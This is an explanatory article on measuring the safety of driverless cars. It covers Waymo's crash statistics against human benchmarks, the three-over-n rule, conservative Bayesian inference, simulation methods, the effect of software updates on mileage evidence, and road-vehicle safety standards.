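Waymo compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Its published percentages and differences imply the crash counts in this table:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
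| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Remote staff can give a car extra information in an unusual situation, so the record reflects the whole service, not only the networks.

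Waymo's cars had three serious crashes over this distance, and human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, so Waymo's true average could be higher. If it were 8.8, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing three or fewer crashes, and the reduction would still be 85 per cent.

The evidence from single cities can be much weaker. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so they would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

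### Where the human benchmark comes from

Waymo builds the human figures in four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records, for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where Waymo operates.
2. Count the vehicles in those crashes, not the crashes themselves.
3. Add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

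The second step is needed because a crash can involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company knows only its own cars' mileage, so its rate is comparable to the per-driver rate. US crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with total crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

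The third step raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes, which favours Waymo. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this allowance, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, although people probably fail to report some of those too.

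The benchmark for injury crashes depends heavily on location, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

### What independent researchers accept and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The study covered crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent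 higher than human drivers'.

The researchers had to read crash descriptions and decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance, at the rate of 4.06 per million miles given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). To produce the whole difference by mistake, the researchers would have had to leave out about 140 reportable crashes, so their judgement affects the size of the result much more than its direction. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the lower figure for San Francisco.

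Most of the remaining dispute is about whether the average driver is the right comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Braking alone is unlikely to explain the result. Waymo says that rear-end crashes are about a quarter of all crashes and that automatic braking prevents about half of them, which would reduce the total by only about an eighth. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

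Distracted and drunk drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Before release, Waymo tests its software against a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers. A car could be much safer than the average driver and still make mistakes that a careful driver wouldn't.

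Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that crash totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Waymo's experience in May 2026 supports his point that the totals can miss a problem. The company paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents at freeway construction sites in Phoenix, so crash counts there would not have revealed the problem.

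IIHS accepts that these cars are safer on a limited scale, but doesn't think current federal data are good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The study *Rise of the machines* also warns in its abstract that reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

### The three-over-n rule

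Let p be the probability of a failure in one hour of operation. If it is the same every hour and the hours are independent, the probability of no failure in n hours is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is

p ≤ 3/n

Showing that a system meets aviation's ceiling of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour therefore takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, or 85 years for a fleet of 4,000, about the size of Waymo's. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles per hour, they have driven for about 18 million hours. Even a perfect record over that time would only show that the failure rate is below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a bound 170 times higher than aviation's ceiling.

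In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in Britain made this case against relying on testing for life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an assessor starts with no preference among failure rates, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only an even chance of running another n hours without one.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to cars in 2016. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Showing that a car is 20 per cent better takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, average drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better car about 43. Chance can easily change the 43 by about ten, nearly the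 whole difference. A car that really is 20 per cent safer would have only about an even chance of passing the test.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly 275 million miles, but its record isn't free of deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If this were the only death, the upper limit would be 4.7/n, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national average. The death belongs in the comparison even though the Waymo was struck from behind, because the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. The comparison is still rough, since the national rate covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

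### Adding confidence from other evidence

The rule uses only the test miles, while Bayesian inference also uses what the assessor believed beforehand. It starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few assessors can justify a full set of starting probabilities, and an arbitrary choice can decide the result when there are few or no failures.

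Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need only a limited statement, for example that the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then considers every set of probabilities consistent with the statement and uses the least favourable one. Call the assessor's confidence θ, the very low target rate ε and the rate to be demonstrated p. The worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a clean record is least able to expose it. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

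θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

For this to reach 95 per cent, n must be at least ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε). With p at the human death rate and ε a hundredth of it, the results are:

| Confidence before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows that an assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no driving. That confidence rests entirely on other evidence, which might be simulation, the record of similar systems, or verification of a simple backup like the one in the Simplex architecture. Zhao and colleagues suggest judging it by asking what fraction of similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. For learned controllers there are few such systems to count, so 90 per cent confidence would be hard to defend.

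The method can also be much stricter than the ordinary rule. With 90 per cent prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary rule would require 435 million. The increase is large because the prior allows for the car being almost perfect. A death would be very surprising in such a car, so it counts heavily against the assessor's original confidence.

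Missing details in the data can make the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can interrupt the driving software. The monitor can fail by missing a hazard or by braking when there is none. They show that if a log records four failures but not their types, even cautious use of the log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Determining the type also takes work because, once the monitor has braked, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise and have to reconstruct it in a simulator.

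### Making rare events common in simulation

Importance sampling makes dangerous events frequent in a simulator and then corrects for the change. Each simulated outcome gets the weight

f(x)/g(x)

where f(x) is its probability on real roads and g(x) its probability in the altered simulator. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, and the simulator makes this happen in half of all miles. In 10,000 simulated miles there would be about 5,000 such events. If the car hits the pedestrian in 50 of them, each collision has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated rate is

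50 × 0.00002/10,000 = 10⁻⁷ per mile

Ordinary simulation would need about 500 million miles to produce 50 of these collisions.

The saving depends on a trustworthy model of what causes the rare crashes. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. A cause the engineers didn't think of is worse. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million miles because it misreads an overturned lorry. The simulation has only about 5,000 miles without a pedestrian, so even if it includes such lorries, it will almost certainly miss this crash. The true rate would then be 11 times the estimate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

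Adaptive stress testing needs less information about frequencies if engineers only want to find faults. A search program, often using reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise and the movements of other road users. It gets a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method to search for near mid-air collisions between aircraft using ACAS X, the system that includes ACAS Xu.

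A search like this may find a failure in a few thousand runs that random simulation would take millions to reach, and engineers can then fix it. The search doesn't measure how often the car fails, because the program guides the simulation towards failures and may find only one of the many ways they can happen. If it finds none, either the car is very safe or the search was poor.

Another way to concentrate on rare events is to reconstruct fatal crashes, as Waymo did for Chandler, Arizona. Its engineers simulated crashes between human drivers and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, particularly the second, because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. But the sample contains only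 crashes that people had, so it can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

### Why an update weakens old mileage

All the mileage calculations above assume that the car stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore require the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version. Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere in its input range, so a million failure-free miles with the old version may include situations that the new one handles badly.

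Discarding all the old miles would be wasteful if the new version is probably at least as good. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much they still count. Let an old version have 69 million miles without a death, enough to match human drivers with 95 per cent confidence if the assessor started at 90 per cent. The new version then needs the following:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
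|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. In the worst case, the old version was excellent and the new one isn't, and no amount of driving the old version can rule this out. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

Some companies have pointed to a falling rate of disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied this trend in 51 months of Waymo's data. Extrapolating the trend may help a company plan its testing, but can't show that the next version is safe, because a single bad update can raise the rate again.

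Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but much less so for approving the next version. Testing each version separately is partly feasible for more frequent outcomes, such as serious crashes. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a version that drives about 14 million miles without one has shown that it is better than the benchmark. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two reports, so its fleet could drive that far fairly quickly. However, the version would already be carrying passengers before the result was known, and the result would provide little evidence about deaths.

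### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

The main standards divide dangers by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction. For example, a network that misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat may be working as designed. The standard requires developers to find the conditions that lead to such errors, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800 as adapting both standards to AI. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle, with evidence that others can examine, but it doesn't set a required mileage or crash rate.

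The United Nations has recently adopted a similar approach. Its vehicle-rules forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and these countries can notify the UN if they don't intend to apply it. A parallel Global Technical Regulation takes effect through national rules. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the global version, a manufacturer must provide:

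- a safety management system, which UN News (2026) says must be audited and cover the system's whole life
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, with evidence that the simulation is credible
- a safety case showing that the system can do all of the driving safely
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service.

The UN rules require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but it is harder to measure for the reason already given. The rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, so assessors in different countries may reach different conclusions from similar evidence. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the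 rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Waymo already divides the work in this way. It uses its own approval criteria to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release, and its safety case is the argument for trusting that process. The crash record provides a check on the process after release. Companies can also limit the harm from a wrong decision by starting with a few cars and adding more as failure-free miles accumulate. Salako and Muhammad cite work that uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how far such a fleet can drive at each stage.

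A good record could in turn support the next safety case. If a company had released 50 versions and none was worse than the one before, the three-over-n rule would give an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the share of bad releases. That would justify roughly 94 per cent confidence that the next release would be no worse, provided that the approval process and the kinds of change stayed much the same. The company would also need to drive each version far enough to detect whether it was worse, which for deaths would again take hundreds of millions of miles.
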